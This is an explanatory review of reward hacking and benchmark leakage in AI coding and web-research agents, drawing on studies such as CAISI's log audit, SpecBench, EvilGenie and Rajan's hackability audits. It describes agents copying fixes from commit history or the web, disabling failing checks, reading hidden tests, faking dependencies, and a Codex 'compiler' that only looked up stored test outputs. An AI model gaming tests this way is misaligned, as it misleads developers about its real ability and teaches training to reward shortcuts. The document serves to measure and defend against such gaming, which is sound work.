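The leak has also affected public rankings. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE has different tasks, so the change in ranking does not measure the effect of the leak alone.

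Dan and colleagues went further than blocking GitHub and let the agent reach only the server that runs the model. They also repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 original tasks, mostly because of faults in the instructions or the grading, which left 642. On this revised benchmark, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solved 87.2%. Because of the repairs, these scores cannot be compared directly with Cursor's, but a newer model can evidently solve nearly all the repaired tasks without fetching the fix.

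Opus 5 also looked for fixes less often than Cursor's results might suggest. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Cursor's auditor found Opus 4.8 copying from the web in 57% of its attempts. Jain concludes that reward hacking is much more common in newer, more sophisticated models, though he notes that the pattern is weaker in OpenAI's GPT models. His figures support that conclusion for Opus 4.6 to 4.8, but the low rate for Opus 5 suggests that the trend need not continue. Opus 5 ran with different prompts and tools, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model itself had changed.

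Closing the network did not stop every false pass. In a few runs, agents that could not download a software component made a fake one outside the patch they submitted. Their solutions passed the tests in the environment where they had worked, but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a fresh copy of the task. A sealed score is therefore more reliable if the verifier runs on a computer that the agent hasn't changed.

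### Agents that search the web for answers

The same kind of leak affects agents that research questions on the web, although their tasks have no tests to run. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five such agents with and without safeguards. The safeguards block sites known to host benchmarks, pages with a benchmark's name in the address, and searches that mention it, and they restrict access to files on the agent's computer.

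An attempt counted as a leak only if two checks agreed. Fixed patterns first flagged searches and page requests aimed at benchmark material, and a language model then checked whether the returned page closely matched the original question. The leak rate ranged from 2.1% to 11.2% of attempts, and the safeguards lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

Agents-A1 lost the most. Its accuracy on the questions in its leaked attempts was 91.6% without the safeguards and 46.5% with them. These attempts made up 11.2% of the total, so the formula above gives a loss of 0.112 × 45.1, or about 5.1 points, which matches the measured fall. Only 3.3% of Apodex-mini's attempts leaked, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%, and its overall score hardly changed. Like Opus 4.8, it often found leaked answers that it could have reached another way.

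These losses are much smaller than those on SWE-Bench Pro. Pang and colleagues were also promoting their own search agent, for which they report neither a leakage rate nor a test without the safeguards. Their comparison confirms that run-time leakage can raise scores outside programming, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect on code repair.

### Cheating in a government institute's logs

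Evaluators had found the same behaviour in earlier models, at far lower rates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched logs it had collected for other purposes, and Hamin and Edelman published the findings in November 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, so a solution can be cheating even if the model broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

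CAISI also used language models as reviewers, but gave them more information than Cursor gave its auditor, including the original score and the intended solution as well as the transcript. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. A reviewer that has the intended solution can recognize a copy more easily, though knowing that an attempt passed might influence its verdict.

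Models succeeded by retrieving answers in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, GPT-5 found an answer online three times and OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. CAISI found Opus 4 looking at later commits, but never at the fix for its own task.

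Deceiving the grader was more common on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where the agent has to exploit a particular known weakness in a server. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent succeeded by overwhelming the server instead. In at least 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified logs, the agent succeeded by fitting the code to the tests, for example by disabling a failing check. Blocking network access would not have prevented these cases.

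CAISI found that attempts at cheating were much more common than successes. All the models it examined on Cybench tried to guess the secret text that proves a puzzle is solved, but none ever guessed correctly. These guesses earned no points, so a drop in score would not reveal them.

CAISI's figures are the share of all logs in which a model succeeded by cheating. The equivalent figure for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's audit is about 55%. CAISI's figures are lower bounds, since its reviewers may have missed cases, but missed cases alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference. The two studies also used different models and benchmarks. Cursor's later models, its prompts and its benchmark probably all contributed, but we can't tell from the two studies how much each did.

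### Looking for answers in the training data

Most earlier work dealt with static contamination. The simplest check compares the date of each task with the model's training cut-off. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues found that more than 94% of the issues in SWE-bench predated the training cut-offs of the models then in use.

Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches that GPT-4 produced with a harness called SWE-agent and that passed all the tests. In 33% of cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Another 31% were wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the code from the reference fix, and passed because the tests were weak. Excluding these suspicious patches reduced the reported score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The same system scored 0.55% on newer issues, which they had selected so that the text did not contain the solution.

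These results come from early agents and are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The last drop did not prove that GPT-4 had memorized the older tasks, because the newer tasks may also have been harder. An answer written in the issue is a separate problem. It doesn't depend on training data, and blocking network access won't remove it, so someone has to read the task to find it.

Searching the training data for the tasks gives more direct evidence. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) describes an earlier study, LessLeak-Bench, that did this for StarCoder, an open model. The LessLeak-Bench researchers searched automatically for duplicates, had experts check the matches, and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of the full SWE-bench in the training data.

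Without access to the training data, Prathifkumar and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seen the benchmark before. They gave the models only the text of an issue, with no code or list of files, and asked which files the fix would change. The models should usually have been unable to tell. Claude 3.5 named every changed file for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. It did so for 12.2% of the tasks in BeetleBox, a set of issues from other popular projects, and for 12% to 17%, depending on the month, of those in SWE-rebench, which collects newer issues. The researchers concluded that the models had probably seen SWE-bench Verified in training.

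Part of this large gap may have causes other than memorization. Fixes that change several files are harder to predict in full than fixes that change one, and the sets may differ in how many of these they contain. When Prathifkumar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named at least one changed file, the gap was much smaller, with Claude 3.5 scoring 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on BeetleBox. When they also supplied the list of files, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the SWE-rebench issues from January 2025 (87.2%) than on SWE-bench Verified (83.6%). A model might also know the layout of a famous project without remembering a particular fix. The results are good evidence that the model was familiar with the benchmark's projects, but weaker evidence that it had memorized the answers.

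A simpler memory test for questions with short answers is to take away the search tools. Pang and colleagues did this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions without looking anything up, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's result to the growing breadth of its knowledge. Such a model may start with a plausible answer and use the web mainly to confirm it, so even an honest score with search tools may be weak evidence of its ability to find unfamiliar information.

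### Clean training data and a leaking environment

Keeping a benchmark's answers out of training data does little to stop an agent from finding them during a task. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) took its public tasks from projects whose licences make AI developers likely to leave them out of training data. Scale AI also kept some repositories unpublished and obtained others from private companies. Even if these precautions worked perfectly and the model had never seen the fix for a public task, the agent could still find it on GitHub or in the repository's later commits.

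Suppose the bug in the duration library is a week old and the model's training data ended months ago. The issue passes the date check. A search of the training data finds neither the report nor the fix, and given only the issue, the model cannot name the file that needs changing. The agent then downloads the latest release of the library and copies the line that removes the spaces. All three results were correct, but no examination of the model before the run could have revealed this leak, because the agent got the answer during the run.

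Newer tasks can therefore reduce the risk of memorization without reducing the risk of retrieval. CAISI makes the same point about benchmarks newer than the models they test.

Conversely, sealing a run does not remove what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes in their revised benchmark are older than the models they tested, so the 99.4% score may include fixes that Opus 5 had memorized. To rule out both memorization and access to the fix during the run, a developer would need tasks created after the model's training data ended and an environment that contains no route to the fix.

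## Comparing visible tests with held-out tests for the same task

An agent working on a new task in a sealed environment has no fix to copy, but it can still write a wrong solution that passes the tests. To measure this, a developer can write a second set of tests for the same task, hide it from the agent, and compare the pass rates on the two sets. Smith and colleagues did this in 2015 with tools that repaired short homework programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) did it with agents that write whole programs.

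### Single features and combinations of features

SpecBench's 30 tasks range in size from a JSON parser, whose reference implementation has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, whose reference implementation has about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with functions to fill in, and visible tests that it can run while it works.

Each visible test checks one feature. In a task to build a database, for example, one test joins two tables and another groups rows that share a value. The held-out tests combine features, so a single query might join an employee table to a department table, group the result by department, and keep only some of the groups. The agent never sees these tests, and their results are not used to build the program.

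The specification tells the agent that users will combine the features, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect any program that meets the specification to pass both. They call the difference the reward hacking gap:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The average task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. Suppose an agent's database passes 57 of the visible tests (96.6%) and 50 of the held-out tests (53.8%), a gap of about 43 percentage points. A developer who saw only the visible results would think the database was almost finished, although it fails nearly half of the combined queries in the held-out tests.

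The gap is informative only alongside the held-out pass rate, because a program that doesn't work at all fails both sets and so has a gap of zero. This happened in some attempts to build a C compiler.

### High visible scores and much lower held-out scores

Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode, run with several other models. A separate search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its work. The researchers compared three search methods. Linear always revises the latest version. Autoresearch also works along a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE can branch, and it usually continues from the version that passes the most visible tests.

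Most combinations of agent and search method passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores with all three methods. No method was best for every agent. Codex got its highest held-out score with AIDE, for example, but OpenCode had its largest gap with that method.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. The agent responds to the visible tests at each step, so it can keep fixing single features without building the shared parts that combinations of features need.

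The gap between visible and held-out scores can grow even as the program improves. If a compiler goes from 53% to 97% on the visible tests and from 43% to 70% on the held-out ones, its gap grows from 10 to 27 points. The large gaps late in a search show that the visible score increasingly overstates the program's quality, but they are weak evidence that a shorter search would have produced a better program.

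### Larger programs and a weak statistical fit

The largest gap between the visible and held-out pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks below 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. This level rises by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the abstract, or 27 according to the body of the paper. At 27 points, it would rise by about 50 points from the JSON parser to the operating system kernel.

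The fit has an R-squared of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. With so much scatter, the difference between 27 and 28 is unimportant. The result supports the claim that very large gaps were more common on the larger tasks in this benchmark, but not the paper's description of the gap as scaling "predictably". A developer could not use the fitted line to estimate the gap for a particular 50,000-line project.

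The roughly 2,000 runs cover only 30 tasks, and runs on the same task share its peculiarities. Larger and smaller tasks also differ in programming language, since all the tasks of 25,000 lines or more use C or Go, while most of those below 10,000 lines use Python. Some tasks have few tests. One database task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single failure changes its score by 9 points.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the trend is that the number of interactions between a program's parts grows much faster than the number of visible tests. The test counts fit this explanation. Tasks below 10,000 lines have an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about one test per 100 lines. Tasks above 25,000 lines have an average of 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per 840. Having so many fewer tests per line would produce larger gaps on large programs even if agents worked the same way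 on tasks of every size.

### A compiler that only recognized its test programs

The clearest case of gaming came from Codex on the C compiler task. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a code computed from each program's text. When its "compiler" received one of those programs, it looked up the stored output and produced instructions to print it.

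The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search method, discarded the compiler and kept the agent's shortcut because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning would similarly reward the shortcut if the visible tests set the reward.

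Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. In one attempt at a database, an agent wrote separate code for each type of operation. The code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join, because it did not share information about the tables with the join code. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests here.

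### Gaming or inability

Weaker models had larger gaps on average, because strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Weaker models may game the tests more, or they may be able to build single features but not make them work together.

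Zhao and colleagues argue that the held-out tests introduce no new requirements, because the specification already calls for the combinations. This is a good answer to the complaint that the tests are unfair, since a program with a large gap has not met the specification, however hard the agent tried. But it does not explain why the program fell short. The reason matters to a developer because a better reward might stop an agent from gaming its tests but would not necessarily enable it to design a large database.

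Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could build the combinations once it had tests for them. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. It barely changed on several other tasks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations there are "genuinely difficult to implement", which would mean that part of the gap reflects the agent's inability to build them.

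Even the fall to 9 points may not mean the program improved, because adding harder tests to the visible set can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score. Suppose a developer adds 40 combination tests to the 59 visible tests in the earlier example, and the unchanged database passes 20 of them. Its visible pass rate falls to 77 out of 99, or 77.8%, and the gap shrinks from 43 points to 24. Only a higher held-out score would show that the database had improved.

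The two sets can also differ in what they cover. Zhao and colleagues ran both SpecBench sets on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developer had tested it on a separate collection of more than 900 C programs and never tuned it on SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points.

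Almost all of this gap came from programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check whether the compiler rejects such programs, while the visible tests check ordinary features such as arithmetic and functions. Nobody had tuned the compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming those tests cannot explain the 14.5-point gap. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as reward hacking against the earlier collection, which contained only valid programs.

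AIDE's own attempts at the task had a median gap of 55 points, so the missing error checks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rest could come from gaming, or from less capable compilers failing more of the difficult combinations. A useful control would be to have the same model build the program from the specification alone and then run both sets of tests on it. Any gap that remained could not come from fitting the visible tests.

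The gap is therefore best read as a measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality. Calling the whole gap reward hacking misleads readers who take the term to mean that the agent intended to cheat.

### Why held-out tests added little on contest problems

Results from an earlier benchmark, *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), are less favourable to held-out tests. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and gave agents a folder containing the problem, the visible tests, and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit all these files, so they had easy ways to cheat. For each problem, the researchers withheld a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten.

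The researchers tested Codex, Claude Code, and Google's Gemini CLI. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. After reading these solutions, the researchers classified seven as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning rules that worked for many inputs without solving the general problem. Of the other four, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case. A developer who treated every held-out failure as cheating would have been wrong about four of the fourteen solutions.

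The held-out tests also failed to catch some bad solutions. In three cases, a heuristic written by Claude Code passed every visible and held-out test. This is expected when the held-out tests are chosen at random from the same collection as the visible ones. A heuristic that fails on 5% of the inputs in that collection still has about a 60% chance of passing ten random tests (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If no input in the collection breaks the heuristic, the held-out tests can't catch it, however the collection is split.

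Gabor and colleagues had more success with language models as judges. The judge read the problem and the submitted code, then classified the solution as reward hacking, a heuristic, or a legitimate attempt. On problems with clear and correct tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as reward hacking and missed no known hacks. It did worse on the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Adding held-out tests to the judge's verdict improved detection only slightly.

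These results come from just 12 confirmed hacks among 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code. Human reviewers examined every submission flagged by a judge or another detector, and spot-checked some of the rest. They would probably have missed a hack that no detector flagged, so the true miss rate could be higher.

Both studies can be right because they used different held-out tests to answer different questions. EvilGenie checked whether an agent had cheated, using held-out tests from the same collection as the visible ones. SpecBench measured how well the program worked, using held-out tests that combined features the visible tests checked separately. Random held-out tests would have exposed the table of stored outputs, which failed on every new input, but not the database whose features worked only one at a time. A judge might correctly call that database an honest attempt, even though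 it failed 65% of the queries that combined features.

Program size also matters. A judge can read the whole solution to a contest problem, but SpecBench's programs often run to thousands of lines. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger codebases, and they cite another study in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

They still consider held-out tests useful as a cheap first check before paying for a judge. On problems with clear tests, no incorrect solution that used stored answers or altered tests passed every held-out test. But a developer who sent only the failures to a judge would miss the three heuristic solutions that passed every test, as well as agents that tried to cheat and failed. For example, some of Claude Code's stored answers did not cover even the visible tests.

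### When the agent can read the hidden tests

Comparing visible tests with held-out tests works only if the agent cannot read the held-out tests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a SWE-Bench Pro task in which the agent could read them. The agent, running Opus 4.8, had to fix a fault in how Ansible connects to other computers. Its container (the isolated system it worked in) held a readable copy of the fixed project, including the held-out tests.

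The agent found this copy and ran the hidden tests. It also confirmed that the files it had changed were identical to the developer's versions. The patch it submitted was the reference fix. Blocking network access would not have prevented this, because the fix and the tests were already in the container.

If an agent gained access to the held-out tests in SpecBench in the same way, it could pass every visible and held-out test. The gap between its two scores would be zero, as it would be for an agent that had built a correct program. Even partial access would shrink the gap and make the result look better. A developer who sees a small gap therefore also needs evidence that the agent could not access the held-out tests.

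Shao and colleagues found problems that affected the score in 14 (11%) of the 130 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories they examined, though not all of the problems involved readable tests. They had selected trajectories that looked suspicious, so the 11% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

The audit separately assesses whether the environment exposed an answer, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting score was misleading. In a task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the agent had to train a very small neural network to judge positions in a board game. The builders had left the test positions and their correct labels in the agent's environment, but the record does not show that the agent used them. In another AutoLab task, which asked for a fast way to combine two tables, the agent could read the expected results but wrote a genuine solution.

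Shao and colleagues do not consider either score misleading, but they still recommend repairing both tasks. Even if an agent ignores an exposed answer today, the next model might use it, and so might the same model after training has rewarded it for finding such answers.

When they can, Shao and colleagues measure the inflation by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it, as Cursor did with its sealed runs. This method would detect the copied Ansible fix, which SpecBench's comparison would miss. It would not detect the database with separate features, because that program passes its visible tests without leaked information, so a developer needs both comparisons to detect both faults.

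### Adding the tests after the agent has stopped

The simplest way to keep tests secret is to leave them out of the container until the agent has finished. The standard SWE-bench procedure does this, as *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) explains. The developer must still check that the image contains no other copy, such as the one in the Ansible task.

Even when the hidden tests are added late, the agent may already have edited a test file or created a file with the same name as a hidden test. The paper's procedure therefore restores every file that the hidden tests will change and deletes any file where a new one will go. An attempt fails if the tests still cannot be added. It also fails if the testing program finds no tests to run, since an empty run might otherwise count as a success.

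A cleaner solution is to grade the agent's work in a fresh sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment that the agent has never touched. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training coding agents at Alibaba, describes the steps. The grader extracts the changes to the source code and removes files that do not belong in a patch. It starts a new sandbox from the same image, resets the project to the base commit, and applies the cleaned patch. It adds the hidden tests only after the patch is applied, then runs them.

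Running the tests in a new container leaves behind any software the agent altered and any program it left running to interfere with them. But a legitimate patch can fail there if it depends on software the agent installed while working, so the instructions need to state what the agent may submit.

The patch itself can still contain a change that interferes with the tests. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service for running and grading agents during reinforcement learning, reports that an earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. The service now leaves such files out of the patch and restores the official tests before grading. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark on building software for AI systems, replaces the entire test directory in a separate container, which guards against tampering. It also adds its own hidden tests to the project's official ones, which can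 catch faulty code that the official tests miss.

The same precautions apply when a language model does the grading. *sudo L7* (2026) is a benchmark that grades coding agents against written criteria. Its harness copies the criteria into the container only after the agent's turn ends. It then stops any programs the agent left running and takes the grade directly from the grader's output rather than from a file, which the agent might have tampered with.

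Weak tests are still weak in a fresh sandbox. Before training, *Sandman* runs each task's tests with and without the reference fix, much as the builders of SWE-bench did. This check found two SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests passed with an empty patch, but the faulty duration library task would pass the check. To find that fault, someone has to write plausible wrong solutions and run the tests on them.

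A fresh sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from submitting a copied fix, since a correct patch passes wherever the grader runs it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues therefore also remove later commits and audit the trajectories. When they confirm that an agent retrieved a fix, they score the attempt as zero and keep it in the total. If they dropped these attempts instead, an agent could raise its average by cheating on the tasks it was most likely to fail.

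The tests may also reach the agent through the harness, a route that *CoHARL* had to close. *CoHARL* inspected the five harness versions accepted in its main run and found no code that gave the agent the hidden tests, but it cautions that reading the code does not rule out other routes.

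## Attacking the training environments before the agent does

Developers can find weak tests by running wrong solutions against them, and language models can now write many such solutions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) calls a verifier *hackable* if an agent can earn full reward without doing what the task asks, and calls fixing such a verifier *hardening*. For example, agents in KernelBench write fast programs for graphics processors, and the verifier measured speed with a timing function that the agent's code could replace, so a slow program could appear infinitely fast. Moving the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify would prevent this.

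### Finding wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a model to attack the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it was not allowed to repeat. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and Rajan ran those in which the model expressed high confidence.

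A passing patch may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix in two stages. The first compared the changed lines, ignoring spacing and comments, to catch copies. For the second, another model wrote a short probe program that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the probe twice on the reference fix, dropped any input whose result varied, and then ran it on the attacker's patches. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix.

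Earlier audits relied on a language model or a person to confirm hacks. One of them, the hacker-fixer project, found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks were hackable.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so a hackability rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor also names the attacker. Sonnet 5.5 had access to the reference fix in those runs, which an agent in training would not. When Rajan withheld the fix, the rate fell to 32.0%.

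Without that excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference fix, even though the prompt asked for wrong solutions. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, though Rajan notes that the model may also have memorized some fixes. Counting every passing patch as a hack would have overstated the problem.

Two correct fixes can also treat an unusual input differently, so a difference from the reference fix is not always an error. On 21.8% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's passing patches differed from the reference fix on an input that the issue describes. This is a better estimate of how many tasks accept a wrong solution than the 57.8%, which includes differences on any input.

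Some of the patches were plainly wrong. One changed the program's behaviour only when either of two particular tests was running. Another responded to every input of a certain type with the exact text the test expected.

### What makes an added test a repair

Suppose a calendar library's leap-year function returns true for every year divisible by 4. A user reports that it is wrong about 1800 and 1900, and explains that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The developer adds this rule to the function. The hidden tests check that 1800 and 1900 are not leap years and that 2000 and 2024 are.

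An agent instead adds a lookup table marking 1800 and 1900 as ordinary years, and keeps the old rule for every other year. The patch passes all four tests but still treats 2100 as a leap year.

Rajan counts an added test as a verified repair only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch. Both conditions are necessary, as three possible tests show:

| Added test | Reference fix | Patch with lookup table | Result |
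|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 is a leap year | passes | passes | blocks nothing |
| 2200 is a leap year | fails | passes | rejects the correct fix |
| 2100 is not a leap year | passes | fails | verified repair |

The test for 2100 is also fair, because the rule in the issue determines the answer, so any correct fix will pass. If this test leaked, an agent could add 2100 to its table. A stronger test would pick several century years at random on each run, so the agent could not list them in advance.

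Language models often write tests that don't meet the first condition. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block particular wrong patches, then ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference fixes failed 65 (61.9%). One test required a function to decode text, although the function's documentation says it encodes text. In training, such a test would penalize the correct fix.

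Asking a language model to check the tests did not solve the problem. Over four versions of the procedure, a judge model predicted 92 times that a test would block its target patch. Running the tests settled 61 of these predictions, and only 31 were correct. In the other 30 cases, 14 tests failed on the reference fix, and 16 passed on both the reference fix and the target patch, so they blocked nothing.

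In the clearest comparison, the judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The first version of Rajan's paper had relied on such verdicts and reported 9 of 11 tasks as repaired.

### Wrong fixes in data that trained a model

Rajan then applied the same checks to patches that had already been used in training. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Its developers released 5,016 trajectories they had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept only trajectories whose patches passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned to imitate.

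The first pass examined one trajectory per task in 12 repositories. Of the 873 patches that gave clear results, 169 (19.4%) differed from the reference fix on an input described in the issue. A model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 wrong and 91 harmless, for example because they returned the same items in another order. The other 18 were unclear.

The 60 wrong fixes are 6.9% of the 873. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of them and judged another 32 patches wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% counting only the patches both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that at least one judged wrong.

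A second pass over the remaining trajectories raised the total to 324 confirmed wrong fixes, about 6.5% of the 5,016. Rajan produced a verified repair for 290. For the other 34, none of the tests the model wrote met both conditions.

Two wrong patches counted as good examples in training. One recognized the random numbers the test would use and returned answers from a table. The other left two security checks out of a login service, which could have been an honest mistake.

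It is unclear how much this harmed the trained model. Rajan makes no claim about it, and cites an experiment on short programming problems in which training with leaky tests changed scores on held-out tests by only 0.20 points. That is some evidence that occasional false passes do little damage, but the tasks were much simpler than repairing a repository, where an agent has many more possible shortcuts that training can reinforce.

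### Attacks on a repaired benchmark

Rajan also attacked SWE-Bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had already spent 404 engineering hours repairing. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 100 sampled tasks twice, once with the information an agent would normally have and once with access to the tests as well. On 23 tasks, at least one wrong patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed an added test that the reference fix passed.

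One task asked for a program that rewrites queries, and the passing patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another asked for a security option, and the patch rejected only the two inputs used in the tests. Rajan produced a verified repair for all 23 tasks. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the probes did not show whether it was correct.

The attacker was trying to pass without solving the task and could read the tests in half of its attempts, so these results do not mean that 23% of the published successes on the benchmark are false. Rajan measured both hackability and false successes on DeepSWE, where 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%) were hackable but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models (0.9%) were confirmed wrong. The 0.9% is more relevant to someone reading a leaderboard, while the 8.0% matters more to someone using the tasks for training, because training would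 reward the model for finding the same gaps.

Attacks can also miss faults that a simpler method finds. Rajan corrupted the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks and ran the graders on them. Five graders that none of the attacks had beaten accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when every location in the table had been replaced with an invalid number.

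In the audits of SWE-smith's data and the newer benchmarks, models decided whether a passing patch was wrong, without any human labels. All the models came from one family, so the attacker, the probe writer and the reviewers may share blind spots. Rajan describes the counts as lower bounds for the attacker and probes used, but that holds only if the confirmed cases are errors. A verified repair proves that two patches behave differently, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is correct. In 15 cases from SWE-smith that the reviewer considered harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix.

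### How Xiaomi prepared the environments for MiMo-V2.6

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi looked for such faults before training, using a pipeline that checks the tests first and then the rest of the environment. A coding agent attempts each programming task four times. An auditing agent then receives the task, its tests and the reference fix, and the patch, test output and full trajectory from each attempt. The auditor writes down what a correct solution requires, judges each patch, and compares its verdict with the reward.

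If the auditor considers a passing patch wrong, the tests may have missed something, and if it considers a failing patch correct, the tests may require something the task didn't specify. Either result sends the task for further review. In the leap-year task, an auditor that saw three patches with the full rule and one with a lookup table would have good reason to examine the tests. If all four patches used the full rule, the weakness could easily go unnoticed, so deliberate attacks are still useful after such an audit.

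Xiaomi doesn't report how often the auditor was right. Rajan's judge made many mistakes on a similar question, but it had to predict what a test would do, while Xiaomi's auditor has access to the result.

The eight reruns described earlier then check that the tests give stable results. They remove most erratic tests but not all, because a test that wrongly fails one time in ten still has a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row.

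Next, Xiaomi cleans the environment. It removes build logs, earlier test output, leftover patches and compiled copies of the project. It also clears caches outside the project's folder and deletes the later Git history. It isolates the container from the network but keeps the software that the project depends on, so that the agent can rebuild the project offline. Xiaomi also instructs the agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

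A separate "hack agent" then searches the cleaned environments for remaining leaks and weaknesses. Xiaomi gives it examples from early experiments, such as a solution left in a cache or an installed copy of the project, and asks it to look for new ones too. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the cleaning had missed. Each time Xiaomi closed them and reran the agent, it found more, until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

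That result depends on how hard the agent searched and how capable it was. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a similar loop for repairing security flaws, in which one agent writes a patch and another tries to get around it. When the attacker stops finding ways around the patch, *P2Patch* concludes only that it found none within its budget. The patch's security is measured separately, with tests that weren't used to build it.

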